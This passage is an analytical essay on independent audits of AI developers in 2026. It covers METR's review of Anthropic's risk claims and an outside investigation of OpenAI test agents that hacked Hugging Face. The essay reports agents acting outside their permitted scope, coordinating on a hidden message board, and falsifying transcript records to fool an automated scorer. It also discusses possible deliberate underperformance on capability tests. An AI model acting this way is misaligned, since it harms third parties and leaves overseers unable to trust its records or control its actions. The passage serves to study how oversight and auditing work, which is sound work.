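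By November, the same argument had weakened. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much more access this time, including a private version of the report and extensive other data.

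Giving the reviewer more access did not let the public see more evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so reviewers who had seen all of it might still have disagreed.

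With the methods of 2026, access to internals could have overturned METR's October conclusion about misalignment but could not have done much to confirm it. If, for example, a probe and a follow-up intervention had shown that Mythos 5 was deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities, the argument from inability would no longer have held. The reviewers might also have suppressed the models' awareness of being tested and seen behaviour get worse, which would have further weakened the case from alignment training without affecting the case from inability. But if they had searched the activations and found nothing, they would have had little more reason to believe the company's claims about the models' aims, because current methods miss too much. For the claim about ability, permission to train the models would probably have been more useful than permission to read their activations.

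### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out an outside investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was published on the same day in August as OpenAI's and describes what they did and what they could not do.

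No law set the terms of the investigators' work. Goyal and colleagues point out that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting in California, where the law covers only a narrow class of critical safety incidents. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which added the last one. They planned to spend two days at the company's offices but spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

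The investigators could not query the prototype, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators also could not search the company's systems, but they could ask for data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of an unsanctioned message board that the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

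| Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The prototype (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model (about 5%) | Whether other models played a small part |
| What were their instructions? | To solve hacking exercises using only a specified flaw in each program | Whether training to work with other agents made them follow one another's requests |
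| What did they do, and in what order? | A reconstructed sequence of the main actions | Exact times, and actions missing from the transcripts |
| What was their reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and hoped to learn how the scoring worked | Whether the written reasoning was complete |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes; at least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of actions | Whether there was subtler falsification |
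| Did they collaborate? | Yes; about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | How much they communicated elsewhere, though probably little |
| Did the exercises contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30 to 40% were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat | Whether the prototype would behave similarly in other settings |

The evidence is strongest for claims that something happened. An auditor can show that isolation failed without access to activations, because a single authentic conversation between agents that were supposed to be isolated is enough. The investigators had tens of thousands of messages.

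To make claims about how much happened, the investigators needed to know that their records were nearly complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, since even tracing every message would only rule out a missing share of more than 3 per cent. The check is good because it compares two sets of records, but OpenAI supplied both, so it could not have revealed an agent that was missing from both.

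The first 285 or so transcripts also could not show how many agents had found the message board but stayed out of the attack, because OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later set of 1,196 was chosen because the agents had interacted with the board, whether or not they took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. That rate cannot be assumed for all the agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never found the board. If there were 30,000, about 2 per cent took part in the attack.

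The investigators relied on OpenAI's word for some facts. The company attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. It also said when it had copied the message board and that it had not intended the prototype for production. It redacted some details of how it had trained and used that model. One case showed the value of a second opinion. OpenAI considered it infeasible, with the time and computing power available, to work out when individual actions in the transcripts had taken place, but the investigators found a way to estimate those times on their second visit.

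A less familiar weakness was that the investigators relied on AI to read the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse them. This used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model made errors that took the investigators time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have. They could have measured part of this risk by adding transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many the model reported or, if OpenAI had allowed it, by having a different developer's model read a sample.

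The investigators' agreed scope did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI to judge whether it could prevent another breach. OpenAI's own report was unflattering. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that it missed or failed to act on. Such admissions are more credible than reassurances, but they do not show that the company found every failure or that its fixes work.

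The two reports also do not fully corroborate each other. OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own analysis, so where the reports agree, they may be repeating the same finding. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not check its claims. Goyal and colleagues call the work by METR and Redwood the only external investigation, although OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

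The breach also bears on arguments from inability. The investigators concluded that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar capability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore miss what 1,000 of them can do together, even if it correctly finds that a single agent lacks an ability.

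Access to the prototype's internals would not have changed the findings that the agents collaborated and took part in the attack, but it might have helped explain their motives. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This reasoning is somewhat credible because the agents seemed uninterested in altering it, and one wondered whether anyone was logging it. Activations might have shown that some agents also had human overseers in mind, but could not have shown that none did.

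Getting those activations would also have been difficult. A transcript records only text, so someone would have had to run the prototype over it again. Because the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the investigators could have examined the activations for only a few passages, much as they did with the text.

The ability to query the prototype would probably have helped more. In a secure environment, the investigators could have given it 200 possible exercises and 200 impossible ones and compared how often it tried to cheat. If it had cheated on 60 of the impossible exercises and 4 of the possible ones, they would have had direct evidence that impossible exercises contributed to the behaviour. They could also have told it that people would read its transcripts and checked whether it hid more. Both experiments need only black-box access and would have tested explanations that the investigators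 had to infer from records of a single incident.
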